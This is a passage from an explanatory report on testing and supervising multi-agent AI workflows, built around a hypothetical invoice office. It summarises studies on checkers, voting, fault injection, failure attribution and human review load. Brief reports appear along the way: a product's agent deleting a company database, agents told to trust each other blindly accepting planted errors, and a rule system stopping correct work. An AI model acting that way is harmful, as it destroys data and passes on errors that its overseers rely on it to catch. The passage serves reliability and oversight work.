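The checker will also flag good work. If it flags 5% of correct outputs, each stage produces about 24 flags for real errors and 48 or 49 for correct work. That adds up to about 290 flags per 1,000 invoices, two thirds of them false because correct outputs are much more common than wrong ones. At two minutes per flag, the clerks would need almost ten hours a week to deal with them.

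The 80% is the most doubtful number in this calculation, because a second model reading the same smudged scan may misread the same digit. If the checker repeats so many of the agent's mistakes that it catches only 40% of errors, about 70 invoices stay wrong.

| Checker (each flags 5% of correct work) | Invoices still wrong per 1,000 | Flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0 | 0 |
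| After each stage, catching 80% of errors | 24 | 290 | 194 |
| After each stage, catching 40% of errors | 70 | 242 | 194 |
| Once at the end, catching 80% of errors | 23 | 136 | 44 |

By this arithmetic, a single final check that caught 80% of errors would leave as few errors as four separate checks and raise fewer than half the flags. But a final check is unlikely to catch that many, because a drafted payment, like the courteous letter, can look right when the order number is wrong. The office also needs to catch mistakes before the agent sends an email or makes a payment based on them. It could put its most careful check on the reading stage, another just before payment, and use ordinary code in between.

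Checks that work differently from the agent are more likely to catch its mistakes. An IBAN's check digits and the office's own supplier records, for example, don't depend on how anyone reads the scan. To measure what share of errors a model checker catches, the office can give it entries that the agent got wrong in earlier tests, mixed with correct ones. Invented errors would give a less reliable estimate because they may be more obvious than the agent's real ones.

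### Stopping errors at handoffs

Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested checks of this kind on errors that spread between agents. Maat is a commercial program that checks every handoff against written rules, such as a maximum discount or the payout a policy allows, without using a language model. Elina, who works for the company that makes it, built six simulated workflows of 6 to 15 agents, including hospital triage and insurance claims, all using Claude Haiku 4.5. Over 522 trials, Elina planted wrong data where the agents would treat it as authoritative and compared runs with and without Maat.

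In one insurance case, the payout was listed as €1,310, but the contract allowed €810. The wrong amount was in a valid format, so a later agent could have explained and paid it without detecting the error. A rule comparing the amount with the contract stopped it before payment. The model corrected some planted errors itself before they reached this check.

The first version of the paper reported that Maat improved the results of all six workflows. Elina then discovered that three of the scoring programs had given full marks whenever Maat stopped a run early, even if the work was correct. A hand review of all 94 stops found that 45 had caught a planted error and 13 had caught an error that nobody had planted. One was a justified request for help, and the other 35 (37%) were false alarms.

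After the correction, Maat's benefit depends on how one counts false alarms. Among runs that finished or stopped because of a real error, Maat raised scores by 8% to 29% in five workflows. It made almost no difference in software development, where the agents kept returning to the original specification and so had a second chance to notice wrong data. But if a false alarm counts as failed work, Maat made four of the six workflows worse.

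The false alarms came from faults in Maat, not from the model's behaviour. Eight occurred because a rule treated an empty answer as missing information, even when a patient had no allergies. Four occurred because Maat compared a correctly refused insurance claim with the payout expected for a valid one. A fixed rule with such a fault makes the same mistake every time, which makes the fault easier to find. Elina recommends that new rules only record warnings at first while the work continues, so that people can see what the rules would have stopped.

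In ordinary use, the share of false alarms could well be higher than 37%. Elina planted errors in the work, and where real errors are rarer, the same rules would catch fewer of them but still stop about as much correct work by mistake. The study is also small and covers only one model. Elina has a commercial interest in the result, but published a correction that made the product look worse.

### Voting and shared errors

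A system can ask several agents the same question and take the majority answer, instead of checking one agent's answer. Suppose three agents are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.9³ = 72.9%, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

Now suppose half of each agent's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as a page missing from the scan. These shared causes make all three agents wrong in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each agent is wrong about 5.3% of the time (5 divided by 95), and at least two of the three are wrong about 0.8% of the time. The vote therefore fails in 5% + 0.95 × 0.8%, or about 5.8% of cases, and is right in 94.2%. If all the errors have shared causes, the vote is right 90% of the time, the same as a single agent,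 which costs a third as much.

Errors that share a cause tend to fall on the same invoices. When this happens across successive stages, fewer invoices are wrong than the step formula predicts, but when it happens among voters, the vote removes fewer errors than expected.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of calculation to a system that extracts a substance's official hazard statements from pages on the European Chemicals Agency's website. Three models each read saved pages for nine substances ten times, which gave 267 usable runs. The vote kept each statement that a majority of the models reported. An answer counted as correct only if its full list of statements matched the agency's record.

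| Arrangement | Wrong runs | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models' results | Not applicable | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, as observed | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 wrong readings, so it protected well against the weakest model. But GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, and a team that used it alone would have done at least as well with a third of the calls. The researchers therefore recommend comparing a vote with the best single agent available rather than the average one.

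The only wrong vote happened because a call to Gemini failed, leaving two models that had to agree, and one of them had omitted a statement. The step that combines the answers can also fail. If it failed on 5% of cases, the calculated failure rate of the vote would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, about the same as Gemini's alone. Adding agents can't reduce the overall failure rate below that of the combining step.

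The estimates also depend on the mix of cases the system will meet. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of substances would have a single hazard statement and 80% would have several, which proved harder. When they varied the first share between 5% and 35%, the gap between the lowest and highest estimate for the vote grew from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Uncertainty about the agents still accounted for most of the gap, so in this example further testing would help more than better records of what users ask for.

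The experiment provides little evidence about how often models share errors. If their errors were independent, the two weaker models, Gemini and Qwen, should have failed together about three times, but they never did. Gemini's failures all came from one substance and Qwen's from three others, so this could easily be luck. Because failures cluster by substance, ten runs on one substance don't amount to ten separate tests. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the estimates widened to between 0.4% and 33.5% for GPT-5-mini and between 4.8% and 40.7% for the vote. Nine substances, not chosen at random, are too few to decide between GPT-5-mini and the vote.

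### A million steps without an error

Voting can work extremely well when a job divides into very small steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. By the step formula, a model needs an error rate below about one in 1.5 million per move to have an even chance of making every move correctly.

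MAKER gave each move to a new agent. The agent received the current position and the strategy but not the full history, so earlier mistakes couldn't build up in its context. For each move, the system collected answers until one was ahead by a set number of votes. It also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong.

A hypothetical example shows why this is so effective. Suppose a model chooses the right move 99% of the time, and its mistakes always favour the same wrong move, which is the worst case for voting. If the system waits until one move leads by k votes, the wrong move wins with a probability of about (1/99)ᵏ. With a lead of three, that is about one in a million, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error is 34%. With a lead of four, it is about one in 96 million, and the chance rises to 99%. A lead of four takes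 an average of only a little over four calls per move.

The calculation doesn't hold if the model usually chooses the wrong move in a particular position. If it does so 60% of the time, requiring a four-vote lead raises the chance of error to 84%, and requiring a longer lead raises it further.

The puzzle also has features that most office work lacks. The researchers knew a complete strategy in advance and gave it to the agents. Each position fits in a few lines and has one correct next move under that strategy, so the system can count identical answers as votes. It can also collect all the votes before it makes the move. A few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle without any model.

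Copying a bank account number from an invoice has some of these features, and the office could try a vote, although three readings of one smudged digit may all be wrong. Finding out why a supplier raised its price has almost none of them. Each search result determines where to look next, and two good explanations may use different words. METR describes similar work when it says a long task is one that people can't easily split into independent pieces, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem.

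## Testing the whole workflow and finding the cause of a failure

The calculations above treat each stage's accuracy as fixed, but an agent's accuracy depends on its input. Suppose the invented office's matching agent got 97% of matches right when tested on order numbers that clerks had typed. In the live workflow, the numbers come from the reading agent, which misreads some digits. The test did not measure how the matching agent handles those wrong numbers.

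In the workflow, an agent may also lack information that it had when tested alone. Test cases for a letter-writing agent would probably include the buyer's note about an agreed price rise. If the previous agent in the workflow left that note out, the letter would dispute a price the office had accepted.

Two agents can also follow their instructions and still produce conflicting results. If the reading agent gives the total with tax and the matching agent compares it with order totals that exclude tax, every taxed invoice looks too high. A final checker may not help if it only confirms that a letter's arithmetic agrees with the order the letter cites, because it will approve a letter that cites the wrong order.

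### From single agents to the whole workflow

The office should test the smallest parts first, because a failure in a small test has few possible causes. Once each agent passes alone, the office tests the handoffs. It runs a few hundred invoices through the reading agent, saves the output, including any mistakes, and uses it to test the matching agent. It also takes some good handoffs and removes one item from each, such as the scan or the line stating whether the total includes tax. The matching agent should then report that something is missing.

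Whoever writes these tests has to know what each agent should receive and return. *FLARE* (2026), which proposes automatic testing for multi-agent systems, points out that developers usually scatter this information across prompts, agent descriptions, code comments and configuration files. A written handoff form like the one for Harlow Packaging puts it in one place.

The next step is to run the whole workflow, from scan to draft payment, in a test copy that records outgoing emails and payments without sending them. Its accuracy can then be compared with the scores of the separate stages. If each of the four stages were still 97% accurate, the workflow would get at least 88% of invoices right, as calculated above. So if it gets only 80% of a large sample right, at least one stage must be doing worse in the workflow than it did in its own test.

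The team then keeps each failure it has explained as a permanent test case and replays it after every change to the instructions, model, tools or underlying software. One clean replay is weak evidence of a fix, because agents vary from run to run. If an unfixed fault appears in 30% of runs, a single replay has a 70% chance of missing it. It takes nine replays to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%.

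### The failures in 1,642 traces

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, identified 14 kinds of failure. Six experts studied 150 traces from five open-source frameworks. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. The experts started without a list of failures, then described and grouped what they saw until new traces added nothing new.

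Three annotators then labelled traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions together after each round. Their final agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is high, but it covers only 15 traces, and the annotators had just spent about ten hours settling their disagreements. A later round on two frameworks not used to build the list gave 0.79.

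The full dataset has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. OpenAI's o1 labelled most of them. In an earlier comparison with the experts, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of its own labels were right.

The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups. One group, system design issues, includes repeating finished steps and not recognising when to stop. For example, a maths problem about ribbon and gift bows left out the numbers needed to solve it. One agent explained this correctly, but the other kept replying with the same instruction to continue.

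The next group is misalignment between agents. In one attempt to repair the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent searching the code identified a possible fix but sent the planning agent only the code it had found. Later, the testing agent returned output that it labeled as just an example. The planning agent thanked it for running the test and continued as if the test had passed.

The last group is verification failures. One system wrote a chess program and tests that checked whether a knight, bishop, rook, queen and king could each make a permitted move. The tests didn't check whether the program blocked forbidden moves by these pieces, so a rook that could go anywhere on the board would have passed.

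According to the paper, design issues make up about 44% of the failures found, misalignment 32% and verification 24%. These are shares of all failures, so they don't show what percentage of runs had each problem.

They also depend heavily on which systems the researchers chose. ChatDev and MetaGPT, which both imitate a software company, supplied 46% of the traces, and a single framework answering mostly maths questions supplied another 36%. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023. Even with the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder, agents needlessly repeated steps in 96 of 100 ChatDev runs and 35 of 100 MetaGPT runs. Different frameworks could easily have changed the ranking, and newer models would probably change it too. For someone reading their own traces, the list of 14 kinds of failure is more useful than the percentages.

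### What the repairs achieved

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems. In ChatDev, some agents ended discussions before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. The researchers rewrote the roles so that only senior agents could end a discussion, and told the testing agent to look for unusual cases. ChatDev completed 8 of 32 small programming tasks with the original instructions and 11 with the new ones. A redesigned version, which completed 13, sent work back for correction until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that every review was satisfied or the system reached a maximum number of rounds.

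The gain of five tasks out of 32 could be due to chance, and the redesign also let ChatDev work for longer, which may explain part of it. The redesigned ChatDev still failed on 19 fairly simple tasks, such as building a body mass index calculator. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, ChatDev already scored 89.6% before the redesign and scored 91.5% after it.

The other system solved maths problems, and the researchers tested it six times on 200 of them. With GPT-4, clearer instructions that included a verification step raised its score from 84.75% to 89.75%. Dividing the work among a solver, a programmer and a verifier raised it only to 85.5%, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement. With GPT-4o, each change brought the score to about 89%. So a team can't assume that a fix that worked with one model will work with another.

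### Inserting faults on purpose

Testers can find weaknesses faster through fault injection than by waiting for failures. They insert a known error, then see whether the system detects it, contains the damage or repeats the error in its final result. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in live use.

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, defined 15 faults for multi-agent systems.

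| Part of the system | Faults inserted |
|---|---|
| Agents' roles | Conflicting roles; an order to trust another agent blindly |
| User's request | Contradictory requirements; vague wording |
| Planning | A plan nobody can carry out; missing essential information |
| Memory | Deleted history; context cut too short |
| Reasoning | Invented facts |
| Tool use | Wrong tool; wrong value; wrong format |
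| Messages | Returned to the sender; sent many times; sent to unrelated agents |

They inserted these faults by changing prompts, rewriting an agent's output before it reached the next agent or tool, and redirecting messages. They used GPT-5-mini to write plausible false content for the faults that needed it.

The researchers tested three existing systems, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT passes work along a fixed sequence of agents that can all read a shared pool of messages. Table-Critic has a judge that can send an answer back for correction. Camel has two agents that talk to each other. To score each system, the researchers took the tasks it solved without a fault and measured the share it still solved with one.

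| Fault | MetaGPT (sequence) | Table-Critic (correction loop) |
|---|---|---|
| A plan nobody can carry out | 44% to 56% | Over 89% |
| Conflicting roles | 24% to 32% | 79% to 91% |
| Blind trust | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Contradictory or vague request | 14% or less | 17% to 41% |

Camel scored 61% to 70% with conflicting roles and 0% with blind trust. When essential information went missing, Camel kept about 67% of its successes, while MetaGPT kept over 90% because later agents could find the information in the shared pool. MetaGPT also kept over 93% of its successes when messages looped or multiplied, because ordinary code filtered them out. The other two systems had no message component to insert those faults into.

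In the blind trust test on Table-Critic, the researchers told the judge to accept the other agent's answers without checking them, then put mistakes into those answers. GPT-5 nearly always complied. DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model, often checked anyway and so kept far more tasks from failing. A developer who adds the line "the order number has already been verified" to save time could disable a check in the same way.

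Jia and colleagues conclude that correction loops protect a system much better than fixed sequences. But MetaGPT wrote programs, Table-Critic answered questions about tables, and Camel shopped on a simulated website, so the differences may come partly from the tasks. Each system also attempted each task only once. Some tasks would have failed on a second attempt without any fault, especially for Camel, whose fault-free success rate with GPT-5 was just 37.8%. No design can reliably recover a request to sort by revenue after someone has changed it to "organize the data appropriately". The best response would be to ask the user, but some of the systems couldn't.

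Other work supports the general point that structure matters. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made agents give faulty answers in six systems across four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures.

### A fault test for the invoice office

The invented office could test what happens when the reading agent passes on a wrong order number. The team picks 50 past invoices whose correct orders it knows, all from suppliers with a second open order. After the reading agent finishes, the test software replaces the correct number with the number of the supplier's other open order. For the Harlow invoice, 48168 becomes 48163. The scan stays attached, but the software deletes any note about a smudged digit because the test is meant to cover mistakes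 the reading agent didn't notice.

Suppose the two orders differ in items or amounts for 40 of these invoices and are identical for the other 10. The team writes down what it expects before running the test.

| Outcome | 40 invoices with different orders | 10 invoices with identical orders |
|---|---|---|
| Detected: the matching agent finds the right order or returns "unsure" | At least 36 | 0 |
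| Contained: a clerk sees the mismatch before anyone writes to the supplier | The rest | 0 |
| Repeated: the wrong order reaches a letter or draft payment | 0 | 10 |

The format checks should pass all 50, since every number belongs to a real order. The workflow will probably fail on the ten identical orders, because only the number printed on the invoice contradicts the wrong order. The office would pay the right supplier the right amount but close the wrong order, and the problem would appear only when the next invoice arrived. Code could catch these cases by sending an invoice to a clerk whenever the supplier has two matching orders open.

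The team should also run the 50 invoices unaltered, because a few may go wrong anyway. If the altered runs produce no wrong letters in the 40 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that inserts faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. The tool saves matching traces of the normal and altered runs, which a person must then compare.

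### Naming the agent and the step

When a failure happens by itself, nobody knows where it began. In the Harlow case, a clerk would first notice the letter. Someone working backwards through the trace would then see an apparent error in the matching agent's report that the invoice is £282 too high, but that report is correct for order 48163. The cause is the digit the reading agent got wrong earlier, in an entry that looks normal.

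Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction, with all earlier steps unchanged, would have made the run succeed. If a run contains several, the earliest one counts as the cause. The run may still have been recoverable after that error, since correcting a later step might also have made it succeed.

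The Who&When benchmark contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems trying to answer research questions. Three experts labelled the failures by reading the logs and checking websites the agents had visited. This took 84 hours in all, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

The researchers then asked language models to find the same agents and steps, using three methods. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent and was right 53.5% of the time, averaged over the different conditions. Reading step by step worked best for naming the step, with an average accuracy of 14.2%.

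Most of the test used GPT-4o. On a hand-built system with logs of 5 to 130 steps, it found the exact step that caused a failure less than 9% of the time at best, compared with 4% for guessing, and accuracy fell close to zero on the longest logs. When an answer within five steps counted as correct, the best method reached 43%. All three methods also identified the agent most often at fault across the hand-built system's failures. A team could therefore use such a tool to decide which agent to examine first, but a person would have to find the step.

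OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 weren't consistently better than GPT-4o, but these models are old, and current ones may well do better. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) reports much higher figures for newer methods. One of them, DoVer, changes steps and reruns them. It located 79.6% of failures but needed a lot of computation. The paper's own method, FlowFixer, did better without the reruns. These scores measure how often a method finds the right node in a workflow, so they don't measure progress on Who&When.

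Fault injection can also supply failures with known causes. *Aegis* describes a dataset of 9,533 runs made by inserting errors into successful ones, so labeling them doesn't require experts to read logs. Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, but they give the invoice office an easy way to test an attribution tool before relying on it. The office can check whether the tool traces the altered invoices back to the order number in the handoff.

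### Replaying from a corrected step

A claim about the cause is a hypothesis until someone tests it. The office's software saves the state after each step, so the team can return to the point where the reading agent finished, change 48163 to 48168, and rerun the later agents. It also needs to rerun the case from the same point without the change. If the letter appears in nine of ten unchanged reruns and none of ten corrected ones, the wrong digit almost certainly caused it. If the letter appears in only half the unchanged reruns, a single corrected run without it is weak evidence.

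A failed replay is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps go right once the decisive error is corrected, but in a real replay the agents can make new mistakes. If the corrected run still ends in a bad letter, the team has to check whether the letter contains the old fault or a new one. The replay must run in the test copy, or it will send the supplier another letter.

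The best place for a repair is sometimes a later step than the one where the failure began. Suppliers will go on sending smudged scans, so it may be more effective to have the matching agent check the supplier's other open orders before it reports a difference. The team can test that repair by running the same replay with the wrong digit left in.

Finding the faulty step doesn't guarantee a repair either. In an experiment in *Agent System Operations* (2026), a tool identified the exact step in all 72 faulty runs. Adding this information to a system that already detected errors repaired only two more cases, which could easily be chance (p = 0.50), although it did shorten recovery. The remaining failures involved harmful actions that could no longer be undone by the next check.

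### AgentFixer and ordinary software faults

*AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) applied attribution tools to a working product, IBM's multi-agent system CUGA. It used 15 checks to examine the agents' instructions, inputs and outputs, and two further tools to look for root causes. CUGA was tested on 24 tasks involving everyday apps, such as online shopping and music, and solved 14 with GPT-4o, 10 with Mistral Medium and 8 with Llama 4 Maverick.

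One of the faults was an input that used the field name "applications" where the instructions required "available_apps", a difference a person would hardly notice. Such faults were common in CUGA's production use too, where nearly 38% of task failures involved output that the software couldn't parse, for example because a field was missing. A more capable model may make fewer of these mistakes, but a format check in ordinary code can catch them with any model.

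The checks were very sensitive, with detection rates of 64% to 88%, but many of the problems they flagged were harmless. Comparing a failed run with another model's successful run of the same task was more informative. The researchers themselves judged that the comparison explained the failure better than the failed trace alone in 12 of 26 such pairs, and about equally well in the other 14.

In one of the 12, the user wanted to know whether anyone had answered their posted question about a T-shirt fading. The diagnosis from the failed trace alone was a fault in the agent that writes plans for the coding agent, because it had produced no output. Comparison with the successful run pointed to a different planning agent, which had misread the task as checking product reviews instead of replies to the question. The invoice office could likewise compare a failed case with an earlier successful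 run of the same case.

IBM's team then made names consistent across CUGA's prompts, corrected worked examples that contradicted the instructions, and added checks. On 204 tasks from a different test, the share that CUGA solved at least once in three attempts rose from 47% to 52% with GPT-4o, from 38% to 46% with Llama and from 35% to 42% with Mistral. In a task-by-task count across the three models, 30 results improved and seven got worse, so a team has to rerun the tasks its agent used to pass as well as the ones it failed.

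The researchers work for IBM and were testing an IBM product. They also wrote the repairs themselves after reading the tools' findings, so the gains don't show how much the tools contributed. FlowFixer's developers compared their competing method with AgentFixer and found that AgentFixer located 66.8% of failures.

The software underneath the agents changes as well. *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) collected 10,813 issues and 42,213 code changes from eight open-source projects that developers use to build agents, including AutoGen, CrewAI and LangChain. The issues include questions and requests, so not all of them are bugs. If an office builds on one of these projects, an update could break a handoff even though nobody at the office has changed an agent. The office should stay on the version it tested until its replays pass on the new one.

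## Supervising a workflow while it runs

A workflow that has passed its tests will still meet cases the tests didn't cover, so people have to supervise it in daily use. Their limited time is most useful in a few places, including just before an action that nobody can undo, such as releasing a payment or emailing a supplier. An approval point there stops the work until a person accepts, changes or rejects the action. PocketOS had no such approval point before its agent deleted its database.

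People are also useful where the goal is ambiguous. Suppose the invented office gets a bill that is £40 too high from the only supplier of a part it needs next week. The agent can detect the overcharge, but it can't tell from the records whether the company would rather pay the extra £40 than argue with the supplier. A person should decide that before the agent starts preparing a dispute.

Sometimes a reviewer has evidence the agent lacked. A buyer who agreed to a price rise by phone can quickly explain a mismatch that the agent might never resolve by searching. But a clerk who only rechecks a letter's arithmetic adds nothing that code couldn't do more cheaply. The office should therefore send each case to the person most likely to know about it, even if someone else has more time.

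### Five ways to supervise

| Method | When a person acts | Work it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Before every action | A few actions with serious consequences | Slow, and people start accepting by habit |
| Approving a plan | Before the work starts | Long jobs whose steps the agent can list | What the agent finds may make the plan wrong |
| Reviewing flagged cases | When code or a monitor raises a flag | Many similar cases with few errors | Nobody sees the errors that raise no flag |
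| Interrupting live | While the agent works | Runs that someone can follow as they happen | Someone has to be watching |
| Auditing later | After the work is done | Actions the office can reverse | The mistake has already taken effect |

The invented office could use all five forms of supervision. A clerk approves each payment, and flagged invoice readings get a second look. For a disputed bill with a 300-page contract, the agent first submits a plan to read the contract and two years of delivery records, then draft a query. Approving that plan shouldn't authorise the agent to send the query, and the harness should pause the run if the agent requests a tool the plan didn't include. A clerk can stop a search that has clearly gone wrong, and an audit covers the routine entries.

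### What a reviewer needs to see

In the Harlow Packaging case, a poor approval screen would show order 48163, a bill that appears £282 too high, a polite letter disputing it, and buttons to accept or reject the letter. Everything on that screen is consistent, so even a careful clerk would accept the letter and dispute a correct bill.

A better screen would show the printed order number enlarged from the scan, next to both of Harlow's open orders and their totals. The clerk could then see that the £1,842 bill matches order 48168. The screen should also show exactly what approval will do and who the recipient is, why the case needs review, and which records the agent searched without finding anything. The agent's explanation should appear below the evidence because it can be convincing but wrong. For the most important fields, such as a new bank account, the clerk could type their own reading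 before seeing the agent's.

Reviewers also need practical alternatives to accepting, such as correcting one field, asking the buyer a question or pausing the whole workflow. If accepting takes one click and rejecting means retyping the invoice, a busy clerk has a reason to accept. An approval should cover only the action on the screen, so the harness has to request a new one if the amount or recipient changes. A case should stay paused until someone answers it.

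### The time budget

At three minutes a case, checking all 1,000 weekly invoices takes 50 hours, more than one clerk's working week. Checking only the 290 flags from the office's four checkers takes 14.5 hours. The earlier estimate of almost ten hours allowed two minutes a flag, which leaves little time to open a scan and compare orders. But if the clerk checks only flags, nobody looks at the readings from the 710 or more invoices that have none.

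Some unflagged invoices will be wrong. In the earlier calculation, about 24 invoices in 1,000 stayed wrong even with checkers that caught 80% of errors, so 2% is a realistic rate to plan for. At that rate, the chance that a random sample of n unflagged invoices contains no errors is 0.98ⁿ. For 149 invoices that is 4.9%, so an audit of 149 has a 95% chance of finding at least one error and takes about seven and a half hours.

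An audit of this size is likely to reveal a problem, but it would miss most of the wrong invoices. Two per cent of 710 is about 14 wrong invoices, and the audit would find three of them on average, provided the auditor notices every error in the sample. If the auditor notices only 80% of them, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 91%, and the office would have to audit 186 invoices to bring it back up.

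An audit of a sample usually misses rare errors. If one unflagged invoice in 1,000 has the wrong bank account, an audit of 149 has a 14% chance of including such an invoice, so a clerk has to check the account before each payment. At half a minute each, checking 1,000 payments takes another 8.3 hours. Reviewing flags, auditing and checking payments then take about 30 hours a week in total.

The office should also decide what happens when the work exceeds the hours available. Reviewing 600 flags at month end, for example, would take 30 hours on its own. The safest choice is to let invoices wait. Raising the threshold for a flag would also clear the queue, but it would remove checks in the busiest week.

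### Why reviewers stop looking

These budgets assume that the last case of the day gets the same attention as the first. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise industrial plants, explains why that is unlikely. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which often means watching a system that rarely fails and taking over when it does. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose the skills they need to take over. It is also ironic for a company to install a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions.

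*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) found a related effect in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 CVs, some with the help of AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each CV and followed the recommendation more often. The AI was a prediction tool that predates today's agents, and a CV, unlike an invoice, doesn't contain the correct answer, so the effect could be smaller for invoices. Still, a more accurate agent may not make the agent and its reviewer more accurate together.

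The office can measure clerks' attention by mixing known errors into the review queue, as Weber and Taneja recommend, and removing them before they reach the accounts. If a clerk catches 16 of 20, the best estimate of the clerk's catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of 58% to 92%. Results over several weeks would narrow that range.

### Review load at a software company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

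The engineers reached the target after ten months. By then, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
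| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

People still reviewed more changes in total than before, because there were so many more to review. But the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that most of the extra changes got a lighter review, though it doesn't prove that reviewers stopped paying attention, since someone can read a change carefully and have nothing to say about it.

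He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. These measures would miss many defects, including code that works but is hard to maintain. The company may have reviewed some changes more than necessary, or it may be building up problems nobody has found yet.

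The review trends also come from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and the researchers did not isolate their cause. They recommend planning for review capacity as well as output, deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read.

Weaker evidence from other sources supports the same conclusion. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI in its open-source sample closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that AI-assisted changes on GitHub got human review less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the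 researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

Handing the review to another AI may not make it easier to keep up. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said AI review improved speed and quality, but those who used it didn't report less difficulty keeping up.

### From approving to interrupting

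Experienced users of coding agents seem more likely than beginners to let them run without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40%.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn is everything Claude does between starting work and stopping, which may include many tool calls. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

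The change may have other causes. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting that changes this. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

When people interrupted Claude, 32% of the time it was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of the time it was because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. When Claude stopped on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This supports involving people where the goal is ambiguous, although Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

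A person's ability to interrupt a run while it is happening also depends on how long it lasts. Half of all turns took less than about 45 seconds, which a person can easily watch. By January 2026, one turn in a thousand took over 45 minutes, and few clerks could follow that closely while doing other work.

Anthropic's data can show how its customers behave, but not whether their supervision works. An interruption may be a mistake, and the data don't include errors nobody noticed. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping. Most sessions involved software, which is easier to test than a payment.

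Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because that would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it would benefit from fewer such rules. The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company give Anthropic's view some independent support, but they equally support giving reviewers fewer cases and more time.

### Supervising steps or results

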